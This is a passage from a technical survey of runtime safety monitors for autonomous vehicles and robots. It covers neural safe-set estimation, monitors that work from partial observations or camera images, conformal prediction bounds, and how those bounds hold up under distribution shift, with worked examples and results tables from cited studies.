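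The network itself can also be improved. Lin and Bansal simulate runs from many states, record the actual safety margins and retrain the network to predict them. Errors in the cautious direction count only a thousandth as much as errors in the dangerous direction. They then repeat the check on the new set. At a required safety level of 99.99%, they recovered these volumes:

| Problem | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
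|---|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

In the last row, the original network had errors at every level, so no part of its safe set met the requirement, even though a sizeable safe region existed.

A fallback controller that intervenes only when necessary takes over near the boundary of the safe set. If the network's errors are concentrated there, a vehicle may encounter them more often than these percentages suggest. The simulations also contain no worst-case disturbances, which Lin and Bansal leave to future work. The Hamilton-Jacobi game assumes such disturbances, and random gusts in a simulator would rarely include the worst one.

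### Refining the safe set during operation

Errors in a few parts of the state space can make a single correction for the whole space too cautious in most other parts. The global-to-local method that Smith and colleagues published in March 2026 starts with a cautious set for the whole space and extends it near the vehicle's current state.

To compute the global set, the program simulates pairs of runs from neighbouring starting states and records the largest distance between them at each time step. It lowers the safety margins along each predicted run based on these distances, and keeps the states whose margins remain positive. If the current state is outside this set, the program finds the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulates runs from random states in a ball around that point. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude the closest failure and resamples. It treats the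 ball as safe once every run in a batch succeeds.

The learned controller flies the drone inside either region. Outside both, a planner simulates many manoeuvres and steers the drone back towards the nearest verified region.

Both checks use 158 samples to show that the failure rate is at most 10% with 99.9% confidence. This limit is far weaker than the 0.01% in Lin and Bansal's tests, but the checks have to run in the time available in flight. For the local check, the holdout bound needs only 66 samples for the same guarantee, fewer than the general rule, and 158 successes limit the failure rate to 4.3% at the same confidence.

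The global guarantee is less secure because its proof requires the bounds for all 30 time steps to hold simultaneously, while 158 pairs are the right number for a bound on a single distance. If we count a separate quantity for each step, the same rule requires about 740 pairs.

Smith and colleagues leave the guarantee for the repeated shrinking to future work, but a simple bound is available. Each new batch has at most a 0.1% chance of passing a bad ball, so ten attempts have at most a 1% chance of passing one. The program also draws new balls throughout the flight, and the 10% limit applies to states sampled at random from a ball, which may differ from those the drone visits. Smith and colleagues therefore present the regions as a guide for switching controllers and don't claim a safety guarantee for the whole flight.

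Smith and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race between two drones, with 12 state variables, in which one drone has to overtake the other safely before a narrow gate. Over 500 starting states, the method succeeded more often than all the alternatives, including the learned controller alone and the planner alone. Each decision took 126 milliseconds on average on a workstation with a fast graphics card, but the controller is supposed to act every 100 milliseconds. They suggest computing the whole global set in advance, if there is enough memory, to remove one of the slower steps.

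## Monitors that cannot observe the state directly

Most of the monitors described so far receive the current state as input. A real vehicle has only sensor readings, which are noisy and usually leave out part of the state. Its monitor therefore has to predict danger without knowing the exact state.

### One camera frame, two speeds

Suppose a camera frame shows an obstacle 30 m ahead of the car but not how fast the car is going. At 10 m/s the car needs at most 8.3 m to stop, so it is safe. At 20 m/s it needs up to 33.3 m, so it may hit the obstacle. Whether the car can reach the unsafe set therefore depends on its speed, which a monitor cannot determine from the frame.

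The monitor can still use the frame to estimate a probability. Suppose three quarters of the cars recorded at this point were driving at 10 m/s and the rest at 20 m/s. The probability that this car is in the backward reachable set is then 25%. If every brake strength from 6 to 8 m/s² is equally likely, one in three stops from 20 m/s ends in a collision, so the probability of a collision is a third of 25%, or about 8.3%.

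Both figures depend on the belief, the probability distribution over states given the observations. An engineer who doesn't trust the assumed mix of speeds can build a monitor that raises an alarm whenever any state consistent with the frame is dangerous, but it would also stop all the slow cars.

Earlier frames narrow the belief. In the tenth of a second before the car brakes, the gap shrinks by 1 m at the lower speed and 2 m at the higher one. If each measured gap can be wrong by half a metre, a measured change of 1.5 m fits both speeds, but measurements a full second apart would distinguish them. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023) also uses the controller's commands. For example, if the steering angle has not changed by the middle of a bend, the car is less likely to get round safely.

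When a monitor cannot see the full state, its error rate can include errors that no network could avoid. With the single frame above, the best possible yes/no answer is "safe", which is wrong for a quarter of the cars. If the monitor sees the full state, any disagreement with the oracle comes from the network.

### Estimating the state or skipping it

Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, adapted the neural monitor of Bortolussi and colleagues to noisy and incomplete measurements. They compared two designs:

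- The direct design uses one network, which classifies a sequence of 32 measurements as safe or dangerous.
- The two-step design first uses a network to reconstruct the sequence of states, then classifies the reconstruction with a second network.

In the two-step design, the classifier first learns from true states, but during operation it receives the estimator's imperfect reconstructions. Cairoli and colleagues therefore finish by training both networks together. This adapts the classifier to the estimator's errors and can make the estimator more accurate in the regions that matter for safety.

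They simulated six systems. For a helicopter with 28 state variables, the monitor measured only altitude. For a pendulum, it measured a form of energy that doesn't depend on whether the pendulum leans left or right, so a single reading cannot distinguish a pendulum that is falling over from one that is swinging back upright.

The neural estimator reconstructed the states more accurately than two standard methods on all six systems. For a model of a nerve cell, its average error was 1.2% of the range of the state values, compared with 55% for an unscented Kalman filter and 71% for moving horizon estimation. The difference was smaller for the helicopter, with errors of 5.6%, 8.3% and 12.2% respectively.

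The table gives the share of wrong predictions for five of the systems. "Independent" test sequences each start from a separately drawn state. "Sequential" ones are overlapping windows from long runs, which is how a monitor receives data in operation.

| System | Direct, independent | Two-step, independent | Direct, sequential | Two-step, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.22% | 1.57% | 5.83% | 8.53% |
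| Coupled oscillators | 0.81% | 0.32% | 1.03% | 1.67% |
| Water tanks | 0.89% | 1.07% | 3.05% | 4.26% |
| Enzyme reactions | 1.12% | 0.76% | 1.01% | 0.74% |
| Helicopter | 0.34% | 0.16% | 0.43% | 0.36% |

(The independent figures come from the paper's counts of errors, which imply slightly different accuracies from the printed ones in four cases.)

The two-step design performed better on the independent data, but on sequential data the direct design was more accurate for four of the six systems, including the nerve cell (5.0% errors compared with 9.6%). Cairoli and colleagues conclude that the two-step design performs better overall, but the sequential results are more relevant to a monitor that runs continuously. They suspect that both designs did worse on sequential data because overlapping windows cover the state space poorly, and that recurrent networks might do better.

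Both designs also reject predictions with low confidence or credibility. On independent data, the direct design rejected about 11% of predictions on average and the two-step design about 9%. In the 50,000 independent test cases behind the table, the direct design missed 290 dangerous states and the two-step design missed 224. The rejection rule caught nearly all of these, leaving nine missed alarms with the direct design and 14 with the two-step design. That last difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it gives no reason to prefer the two-step design for safety.

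Windows from the same run are not exchangeable, so the conformal guarantee does not formally apply to the sequential data. Measured coverage was still between 93.4% and 95.9%, against a target of 95%. This is plausible because the calibration and test windows came from the same kind of runs.

### Weighting precomputed risks by a belief

Another approach represents the belief explicitly and computes the risks in advance. The engineer describes the system with a Markov model, which has a finite number of states and gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one time step. The next state depends only on the current one. A hidden Markov model also gives the probability of each possible observation in each state.

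From the model, a program computes r(s), the probability of reaching the unsafe set within the horizon from state s. During operation, the monitor repeats three steps:

1. It moves the belief forward by one time step, using the transition probabilities.
2. It multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
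3. It averages the precomputed risks, weighted by the belief: risk = Σ b(s)·r(s).

Suppose that 80% of camera frames are blurred at 20 m/s and 20% at 10 m/s. For the car 30 m from the obstacle, a blurred frame raises the probability that its speed is 20 m/s from 25% to 57%. The precomputed collision risk is zero at 10 m/s and one in three at 20 m/s, so the monitor reports a collision risk of 19%.

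When a monitor has to estimate the state, its prediction is only as reliable as that estimate. Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan built a monitor that combined Bayesian state estimates with precomputed reachable sets. Cairoli and colleagues later pointed out that the sets were certified but the estimates had no guarantee.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each uncertain transition probability with an interval. The monitor reports the highest risk given by any hidden Markov model that fits the intervals. If the initial probability of the higher speed could be anything from 20% to 40%, the blurred frame would give a risk of up to 24%. The monitor can compute this maximum in time polynomial in the number of observations.

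Skurka and colleagues prove that the reported risk is never lower than an ideal monitor's, provided that the true model lies within the intervals. The ideal monitor has the true probabilities but receives only the observations, so a monitor that satisfies the theorem can still underestimate the risk in a particular run. For example, after a sharp frame the ideal monitor would report a risk of 2.6%, but the actual risk is one in three if the car is travelling at 20 m/s.

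The condition about the intervals is also hard to confirm. Skurka and colleagues start with wide intervals and narrow them using simulated runs, focusing on the parts of the model where the monitor's estimates are still too uncertain. They prove that the model converges to the best one as the number of refinements grows, but this does not show that the intervals contain the true probabilities after any particular number of runs. The engineer also has to know which states and transitions are possible. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a finite model of it has to merge states with different risks.

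The benefit is that the monitor uses known structure. Skurka and colleagues report that their monitors were safer and more accurate than classifiers trained without a model on the same amount of data.

### Forecasting safety from camera images

When a neural network steers directly from camera images, there may be no model of the dynamics and no list of states. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) compares two families of predictors that predict safety from recent images and control commands alone.

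A monolithic predictor goes from past observations to a safety label without forecasting what the system will do. A composite predictor works in stages:

1. An encoder compresses each image into a short code, such as a list of 32 numbers.
2. A forecaster predicts the codes for future images.
3. An evaluator labels the forecast as safe or unsafe.

The encoder and forecaster form a world model, a learned model that predicts future observations from past observations and actions. One can replace the evaluator without retraining the forecaster, as with the trajectory predictors for known states. By contrast, Mao and colleagues noted in 2023 that a monolithic predictor must be completely retrained even when only the prediction horizon changes.

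The 2025 experiments used three systems. A simulated racing car had to stay on its track, and a simulated cart had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright. The third was a donkey car, a small physical car with a camera, which had to stay in the right-hand lane. There were 240,000 training samples for the racing car and 90,000 for the cart pole. For the donkey car, people spent five to ten hours labelling more than 10,000 images by hand.

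The table compares a monolithic image classifier with the composite predictor that did best on the racing car. The composite predictor compresses images into codes from a learned codebook and forecasts future codes with a transformer, a network that can relate any two moments in its input. The F1 score combines the share of "safe" verdicts that are right with the share of safe cases that the monitor recognises. The missed-alarm rate is the percentage of unsafe cases that the monitor calls safe.

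| System | Steps ahead | F1, monolithic | F1, composite | Missed, monolithic | Missed, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.04 | 94.55 | 27.25% | 18.18% |
| | 120 | 79.51 | 89.35 | 39.48% | 27.01% |
| | 180 | 73.83 | 79.03 | 54.11% | 35.72% |
| Cart pole | 10 | 99.65 | 98.65 | 8.41% | 3.56% |
| | 20 | 94.45 | 93.83 | 28.43% | 24.94% |
| | 30 | 95.21 | 88.21 | 34.39% | 28.28% |
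| Donkey car | 30 | 88.99 | 88.18 | 26.35% | 32.12% |
| | 60 | 83.73 | 83.73 | 37.16% | 34.73% |
| | 90 | 77.18 | 77.18 | 42.83% | 41.92% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that composite predictors do better at long horizons. The racing car results clearly support this. On the cart pole, the composite predictor had fewer missed alarms but lower F1 scores. On the donkey car, the two predictors have identical F1 scores at 60 and 90 steps despite different missed-alarm rates, which suggests a copying error in the paper. At the longest horizon, one of the four composite predictors had the lowest missed-alarm rate for each system, although for the donkey car it was only two percentage points lower than that of the best monolithic predictor.

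F1 is a poor measure of safety here because it does not count correctly identified unsafe cases. If 90% of cases were safe, a monitor that always predicted "safe" would have an F1 of 94.7. The missed-alarm rates are more informative, and they are high. The best racing-car predictor by F1 labelled nearly one in five unsafe cases as safe even at 60 steps, and more than one in three at 180 steps.

Some of the composite predictors' errors arise because forecast images differ from the real images used to train the evaluator, so Mao and colleagues adapt the evaluator to the forecast images during operation. The labels describe only the state at the chosen step, so a car that left the track and returned before then would count as safe. Predictors of the time until the first violation would avoid this problem, but those that Mao and colleagues tried performed poorly. No image-based predictor can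 detect a danger that never appears in the images, such as stress inside an aircraft's structure.

### What the calibrated probabilities guarantee

Mao and colleagues recommend predicting the probability of safety because yes/no answers were unreliable at long horizons. They correct the network's raw probabilities with standard methods such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw to corrected probabilities. To measure the remaining error, they sort predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of cases that were actually safe. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

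For the racing car at 180 steps, calibration cut this error from 0.139 to 0.009 for the monolithic classifier and from 0.0515 to 0.0002 for the best composite predictor. For the donkey car at 90 steps, it cut the composite predictor's error only from 0.22 to 0.15, so a typical prediction was still off by about 15 percentage points.

A monitor can have a small calibration error and still be useless. If 70% of all cases are safe, a monitor that always outputs 70% has no calibration error, but it can't warn of anything. The Brier score reveals this problem. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe), so lower is better, and the constant monitor would score 0.21. After calibration, the composite predictor in the table scored between 0.05 and 0.10 on all three systems, so it probably distinguishes safer situations from more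 dangerous ones. This comparison depends on the share of safe cases, because if 95% were safe, a constant prediction of 95% would also score about 0.05.

Mao and colleagues then use conformal prediction to put an interval around each probability. They divide the validation cases by predicted probability into bins of equal size. They repeatedly draw random groups from each bin, with replacement, and record how far each group's average prediction is from its share of safe cases. These differences are the nonconformity scores. Each new prediction that falls into a bin gets the interval "predicted probability ± c", where c is the conformal bound for that bin.

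With a target of 95%, the bounds contained the calibration error in 96.2% of cases for the racing car, 96.1% for the cart pole and 98.5% for the donkey car. The bounds averaged 0.09, 0.04 and 0.06, respectively. The accompanying plots are for the monolithic predictor at a horizon of 18 steps, so these results don't establish coverage at 90 or 180 steps.

This coverage applies to the average error of a group, not to the probability for a single run. Suppose the monitor predicts an 80% chance of safety for every run in a bin, but half of the runs are certain to be safe and the other half have a 60% chance. The average is 80%, so the monitor might report 80% ± 5%, but that interval excludes the true probability for every run in the bin.

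The theorem applies to another random group from the same bin of validation cases, not to new runs. Drawing more groups from a bin adds no information about runs outside it. If the bin happened to contain too many safe cases, every group would share that bias. The evidence that the bounds work on new runs is therefore the measured coverage on the test data.

### Perception errors that depend on the state

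If engineers know the dynamics and the controller, they only need to bound the errors of the perception network, which estimates quantities such as position from images. They can then treat these errors as a disturbance in set propagation. But one bound for all states may be far too wide. If the estimated distance to an obstacle can be off by up to 3 m at long range but only 0.5 m at close range, a single bound has to allow for 3 m even when the car is close.

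Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the state space into regions and compute a separate bound for each. The method has four steps:

1. Use some of the recorded runs to choose the regions and divide the total miscoverage level α among them. A genetic algorithm searches for boundaries that keep the bounds small where the system spends most time and early in the run, when errors have longest to grow.
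2. On separate runs, record the largest perception error that each run had in each region.
3. Compute a conformal bound for each region from these errors, at that region's share of α.
4. Propagate the set of possible states, using the bound for whichever region the state is in.

By the union bound, all the perception errors in a new run stay within their regional bounds with probability at least 1 − α. If they do, the run stays inside the computed reachable sets at every time step. The guarantee covers the whole run because each score is the largest error of a run in that region, whereas the Cadillac's sensor bounds covered only individual readings.

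Every extra region needs a share of α. If α is 5% and seven regions share it equally, each gets about 0.7% and needs at least 139 calibration runs. The guarantee also holds only for the recorded controller and the same distribution of starting states and perception errors.

Geng and colleagues compared their bounds with the single weighted score of Cleaveland and colleagues, which varies with time instead of state. The first test was Mountain Car, a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. Of 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, the team used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate and 2,000 to test.

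With seven regions, the total width of the reachable sets was 4.36, 21% less than the best time-based result of 5.51. The perception errors stayed within the bounds in 95.2% of test runs, compared with 94.2% for the time-based result. With only two regions, however, the total width was over 9, much worse than with the time-based method.

The second test was a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The total area of the reachable sets shrank by only 0.5%, from 2.469 to 2.456 m². The car's proven minimum distance from the walls was 20.95 cm, compared with 19.82 cm for the time-based method with the smallest total area. Test coverage was 97.5%, above the 95% target, so the union bound left some room for tighter sets.

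Geng and colleagues' computation is far too slow for a runtime monitor. The best Mountain Car result took 256 hours, compared with about 48 for the time-based method. The program has to follow each possibility separately whenever the reachable set overlaps several regions or the controller could choose several actions. It merges similar sets to limit their number, which makes the result less precise. For the racing car, allowing 100 sets instead of 500 cut the time from 336 to 109 hours and increased the area by 7%, but did not reduce the verified distance from the walls.

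Looking up a regional bound takes almost no time, so a faster online tool could use the same bounds, but it would have to account for every region that its current set of possible states touches.

### One visual monitor for many requirements

Hoxha and colleagues estimate the robustness of a fixed list of statements about the recent past, so their monitor doesn't need retraining for each new requirement. They prove that no smaller set of estimates would suffice for every combination of these statements by "and" and "or", if the rules for combining the estimates must never reverse an order or enlarge an error. The monitor doesn't forecast, so on its own it can only report that a requirement holds now.

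They calibrate it in two ways, both at a 90% level. The weaker guarantee holds at one randomly chosen moment of a run. The stronger one holds at every moment of the run at once, because its nonconformity score is the largest error in the run.

They tested the monitor on 567 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each 8.8 seconds long. The input was small bird's-eye images drawn from the recorded positions of the road users, not camera footage. The car always kept enough clearance in front, so an ideal monitor would have certified this requirement at every moment. With a history of 16 steps and the weaker guarantee, the monitor certified it at 85.5% of moments, while their alternative, which rebuilds the history from current estimates, certified it at 74.4%. With the stronger guarantee, the monitor certified it at 40.7% of moments and the alternative at 65.5%.

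One requirement was violated at about 4% of moments, and under the weaker 90% guarantee the monitor certified 31.9% of those moments as safe. The guarantee allows this because the violations are so rare. With the stronger guarantee, Hoxha and colleagues found no false certificates for any requirement, but the monitor certified this one at only 52% of moments, compared with 85% under the weaker guarantee.

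These results use a separate bound for each requirement, recomputed from stored errors. The single bound covering every combination of the listed statements would be at least as wide, so it would not certify more moments.

### Requirements defined by reference images

Some requirements are hard to express with distances and speeds, for example "the gripper is holding the object". Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, let an engineer define such a condition with one or more reference images. A pretrained network turns every image into an embedding, a vector arranged so that similar scenes tend to lie close together. The condition holds if the current embedding z is close enough to a reference embedding z_ref:

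‖z − z_ref‖ ≤ ε

The engineer can combine such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until". In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the threshold ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and then 0.427. The last value exceeds ε, so the requirement "the object always stays ungrasped" fails. The robustness is about −0.02, measured in embedding distance, so it has no physical unit.

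Kapoor and colleagues choose ε using recordings labelled to show when the condition holds. They either pick the threshold with the best F1 score or use a conformal method. For the conformal method, they find the largest distance in each calibration run among the frames in which the condition holds, then take the usual conformal bound on these maximum distances. In a new run, the monitor then has a probability of at least 1 − α of recognising every frame in which the condition holds.

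This guarantee protects against missed alarms only for some conditions. If the condition is "the robot is near the obstacle", a missed alarm is a failure to recognise the condition, and the guarantee limits such failures. If the condition is "the gripper is holding the object", the dangerous error is reporting a grip that isn't there. The guarantee doesn't limit that error, and a larger ε makes it more likely.

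In 100 simulated runs of a car moving between corners of a room, the monitor's output matched the true state more than 96% of the time. For the condition of reaching a goal, the conformal threshold raised recall from 83% to 93% but lowered precision from 87% to 79%. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the average F1 score was 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two methods that flag unfamiliar embeddings. The score was only 0.593 on the hardest task, sorting coloured blocks.

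Kapoor and colleagues also tested the monitor on five recorded episodes of real robots handling objects. It had an average F1 of 0.813 and identified the right order of events in four episodes, but not in the fifth, where different stages of the task had similar embeddings. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that answered questions about the same images, scored 0.390. It was a small 2024 model with two billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about newer models.

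## When operation differs from the calibration data

A conformal bound calibrated on dry roads can fail most of the time on wet ones. In the braking example, the predicted stopping distance of 28.6 m plus a margin of 4.2 m gives a bound of 32.8 m, which covers 95% of stops from 20 m/s if brake strengths are spread evenly from 6 to 8 m/s². If rain lowers the range to 4.5–6.5 m/s², the brakes deliver less than 6.1 m/s² in 80% of stops, and the car then needs more than 32.8 m. Coverage falls to 20%. With an obstacle at 35 m, the monitor raises no alarm because the obstacle is beyond the bound, but 61% of wet stops end in a collision.

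Errors in wet stops are not exchangeable with errors in dry stops, and more data from dry stops would only make the bound for dry stops more precise. A difference between the calibration data and conditions in operation is called a distribution shift.

### Where the shift comes from

Weather changes how a vehicle moves, and a dirty or broken sensor changes the input its controller receives. Either can lead to trajectories that are absent from the calibration runs.

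Calibration data can also differ from operation because it comes from a simulator. Many engineers calibrate on simulated runs because real ones are expensive, but a simulator may get the friction, the delays or the amount of noise wrong.

Other agents can also behave differently than they did in the calibration data. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone swarm in which one drone deliberately ignores the common control strategy. Human drivers may react to an autonomous car, for instance by cutting into the large gaps it leaves.

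The monitor's own interventions also cause a shift. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs would end in a violation without intervention. The monitor raises an alarm in 100 runs, including 45 of those 50, and each alarm makes the car brake in time. The logs contain five violations, all in runs without an alarm, and 100 alarms with no violation after them. Nothing in the logs distinguishes the 45 alarms that prevented a violation from the 55 false ones. If an engineer labels all 100 runs safe and retrains the network on them, the network learns to classify states that would have led to violations as safe.

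Braking also creates new situations, such as a car stopped in its lane with traffic approaching from behind. A bound calibrated on whole runs still holds up to the first intervention, because until then the run proceeds like the calibration runs, but it does not cover what follows. To find out what an alarm prevented, the engineer can run the monitor without letting it intervene, which exposes the vehicle to the danger. The alternative is to simulate the rest of the run without the braking, which requires an accurate simulator.

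Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, mention a related effect: models that keep learning during operation continually change which states the system visits. Lin and colleagues leave tests of this to future work.

### Robust conformal prediction

Robust conformal prediction widens the bound until it holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. For example, the brakes deliver at least 6.5 m/s² in 75% of dry stops and in practically no wet ones. No other event's probability differs more, so the distance between dry and wet stops is 0.75.

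If the distance between the calibration and operating distributions is at most ε, the probability that an error stays within the bound can fall by at most ε. To keep that probability at or above 1 − δ in operation, the engineer therefore calibrates at the level 1 − δ + ε. With ε = 0.02, a bound that covers 97% of cases under the calibration conditions covers at least 95% in operation.

Suppose 2.7% of a car's stops are on wet roads and the rest on dry ones. The distance from all-dry calibration data is then 0.027 × 0.75, or 0.02. Calibrating at 97% raises the margin from 4.2 m to 4.4 m, and coverage over the mixed stops is 95%, exactly the guaranteed minimum. This is still an average over all stops, and coverage on the wet stops alone is only 22%.

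With K calibration examples, the exact level is (1 + 1/K)(1 − δ + ε), which must not exceed 1. At δ = 0.05, this requires at least 19 examples without a shift, 33 with ε = 0.02 and 99 with ε = 0.04. At ε = 0.05, no amount of data gives a finite bound. If every stop were on a wet road, the method could not guarantee even 25% coverage from dry-road calibration data.

In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) added this correction to the direct and indirect STL monitors. They show that bounding the distance between trajectory distributions is enough, because calculating an error from each trajectory cannot increase that distance. If the indirect method still split δ = 0.05 between 200 time steps, it would tolerate a distance of less than 0.00025, so they use a single score for the whole run. In a second version,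 they bound the error in each inequality's margin directly, which avoids searching for the worst state in a ball.

The first test of the monitors used a simple example based on an F-16. Random noise was added to the altitude of one simulated flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. The target was 80% coverage, and the assumed distance between the calibration and test distributions was 0.142. The direct method reached the target only with the robust bound. The indirect method reached it even with the ordinary bound, because its worst-case calculations were already conservative enough.

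The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to show a box to a human inspector at moderate speed, then put it down. For testing, Zhao and colleagues moved the range of starting positions by one centimetre in each of two directions. This gave an estimated distance of 0.05 to 0.08 between the calibration errors and the test errors. They kept only runs in which the arm placed the box successfully, so the test excludes failed grasps, which might have produced the largest errors.

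Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) applied the same correction to reachable sets in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*. They trained a neural network to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state, then used set propagation to enclose everything the network can output. They enlarged this set by a robust conformal bound on the network's errors. They created a shift by increasing the noise in their simulators. The table shows how often the errors stayed within the bound after the shift.

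| System | Allowed distance | Target | Ordinary bound | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |
| Quadcopter, moderate shift | 0.15 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter, larger shift | 0.25 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |

The robust bound exceeded its target every time because the worst case did not occur. For the oscillator, Hashemi and colleagues calibrated at 99.5% to allow for a loss of 22.5 percentage points, but coverage fell by only 3.6 points. Coverage for its reachable set was 95.9% with the robust bound and 56.5% without it. The quadcopter's reachable sets contained all 10,000 test trajectories with either bound, because set propagation had made them so large that the correction made no measurable difference.

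### Finding the distance

The guarantee holds only if operation differs from the calibration data by no more than the assumed distance. Hashemi and colleagues checked theirs with 300,000 trajectories, which they could do because their "real" system was also a simulation. Anyone with that many real trajectories could calibrate on them directly and would not need a robust bound. With fewer, a holdout test can check the bound. If 59 independent real runs all stay within it, coverage is at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

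Zhao and colleagues suggest treating the distance as a tuning parameter, as engineers do in robust control. The monitor then tolerates a known amount of shift, but nobody has shown that the actual shift is within that amount. Sometimes an engineer can estimate the distance from its causes. If at most 2% of runs occur in conditions missing from the calibration data, and the other runs match that data, the distance is at most 0.02. Weather records could support such a figure for rain, but not for a sensor fault that nobody anticipated.

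The distance may exceed the limit even when conditions seem unchanged. For two simulated cars in their normal surroundings, Lin and colleagues estimated distances of 0.14 and 0.16, above their miscoverage level of 0.1. Estimation error probably explains part of the excess, since one of the cars had only about a dozen calibration runs. But the monitor's data also differed from the calibration data, because the monitor checks successive moments, whereas the calibration data contained one randomly chosen moment from each run.

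The experiments by Lin and colleagues are not a fair test of robust conformal prediction. For one car in its normal surroundings, they report that the robust bound covered 41% of cases and the ordinary bound covered 92%. The robust bound is wider, so it can't cover fewer cases, and there is probably an error in the code or the reporting.

### Adjusting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about the shift. It corrects the bound after each outcome. If the last error exceeded the bound (a miss), the next bound is more cautious. Otherwise, it is slightly less cautious. The working miscoverage level δₜ follows the rule

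δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where δ is the target, γ is the step size, and eₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a success. With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.01, a miss changes the level by 0.01 × (0.05 − 1) = −0.0095. If the level was 0.05, it falls to 0.0405, and the next bound covers 95.95% of the stored errors instead of 95%. Each success adds 0.0005, so it takes 19 successes to restore the level.

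The rule works because the level cannot keep falling. Once it drops to zero or below, the bound is infinite, so no further miss is possible until successes raise the level above zero. With these settings, the level starts at 0.05 and never falls below −0.01. Each miss beyond the permitted 5% lowers it by 0.01, so the number of misses can exceed 5% of the number of predictions by at most six. This holds for any sequence of errors, even one chosen by an adversary.

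However, the misses need not be spread evenly. The rule allows 1,806 misses in an hour with ten predictions a second, and many of them can fall in one dangerous minute. Suppose 40 seconds of easy driving produce 400 successes. The level rises to 0.25, so the bound covers only 75% of the stored errors. If the car then reaches an icy bridge, the bound can miss 27 times in a row before it becomes infinite. At 20 m/s, the car travels 54 m in that time.

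The monitor reacts even more slowly if it predicts further ahead, because it can check a prediction only after the horizon has passed. With a two-second horizon, it makes about 20 more predictions before the first miss on the bridge can affect the bound. Lin and colleagues handle the delay by comparing the error of a prediction made five steps earlier with the current bound. Their guarantee therefore covers that comparison, but the monitor may have used a smaller bound when it decided whether to raise the alarm.

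### Adding new predictors

A wider bound compensates for a poor predictor by raising more alarms. Lin and colleagues therefore combine adaptive conformal prediction with incremental learning, which improves the predictor using data from operation:

1. Save the trajectories on which the predictor made large errors.
2. Sort them into clusters of similar trajectories.
3. Train an additional predictor for each important cluster, starting from the original one.
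4. During operation, use the predictor whose training data best match the recent trajectory.

Keeping the original predictor matters because, in one test, a retrained predictor improved at corners but became worse on the straight sections. A new predictor normally needs a new calibration set, but the adaptive rule's guarantee does not depend on where the errors come from, so it still holds after the predictor changes.

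The method was tested on two simulated cars. The first was a race car on a two-lane track, whose controller was trained with one other vehicle and then tested with up to five. The second was a small car driving through a square of hallways. Its lidar either lost five of its 21 rays or had random noise added to its measurements. In both cases, the monitor predicted whether the car would come too close to an obstacle within five time steps.

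Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. Timeliness is the number of steps from the alarm to the violation, with a maximum of five. All figures are averages over ten trials.

| Test | Method | Recall | Precision | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race car, up to five vehicles | Ordinary conformal | 0.90 | 0.67 | 4.52 |
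| | Adaptive | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.88 |
| | Adaptive and incremental | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.93 |
| Hallway, five rays missing | Ordinary conformal | 0.56 | 0.85 | 3.13 |
| | Adaptive | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| | Adaptive and incremental | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.75 |
| Hallway, strongest noise | Ordinary conformal | 0.90 | 0.79 | 4.49 |
| | Adaptive | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4.80 |
| | Adaptive and incremental | 0.98 | 0.79 | 4.89 |

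On the race track, the adaptive rule caught more violations but also raised more false alarms. Incremental learning removed some of the false alarms, but about four alarms in ten were still false. The predictor's average position error was 0.33 in normal conditions and 0.63 with up to five vehicles. Incremental learning reduced it to 0.27.

When rays were missing, ordinary conformal prediction still covered 88% of the errors, close to its 90% target, but the monitor missed 44% of violations. The adaptive rule responds only to average coverage, so it had almost nothing to correct. The improvement came from the new predictors, though precision fell somewhat.

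These results probably overstate what the method would achieve on a real vehicle. The lidar faults affected only the controller, while the monitor always received the exact positions of the car and the obstacles. Lin and colleagues also chose different training settings for missing rays and for noise, and ran up to 4,000 passes over the data. A vehicle with an unknown fault would have to choose the settings itself, and would have no improved predictor until training finished.

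### Adapting to a single image

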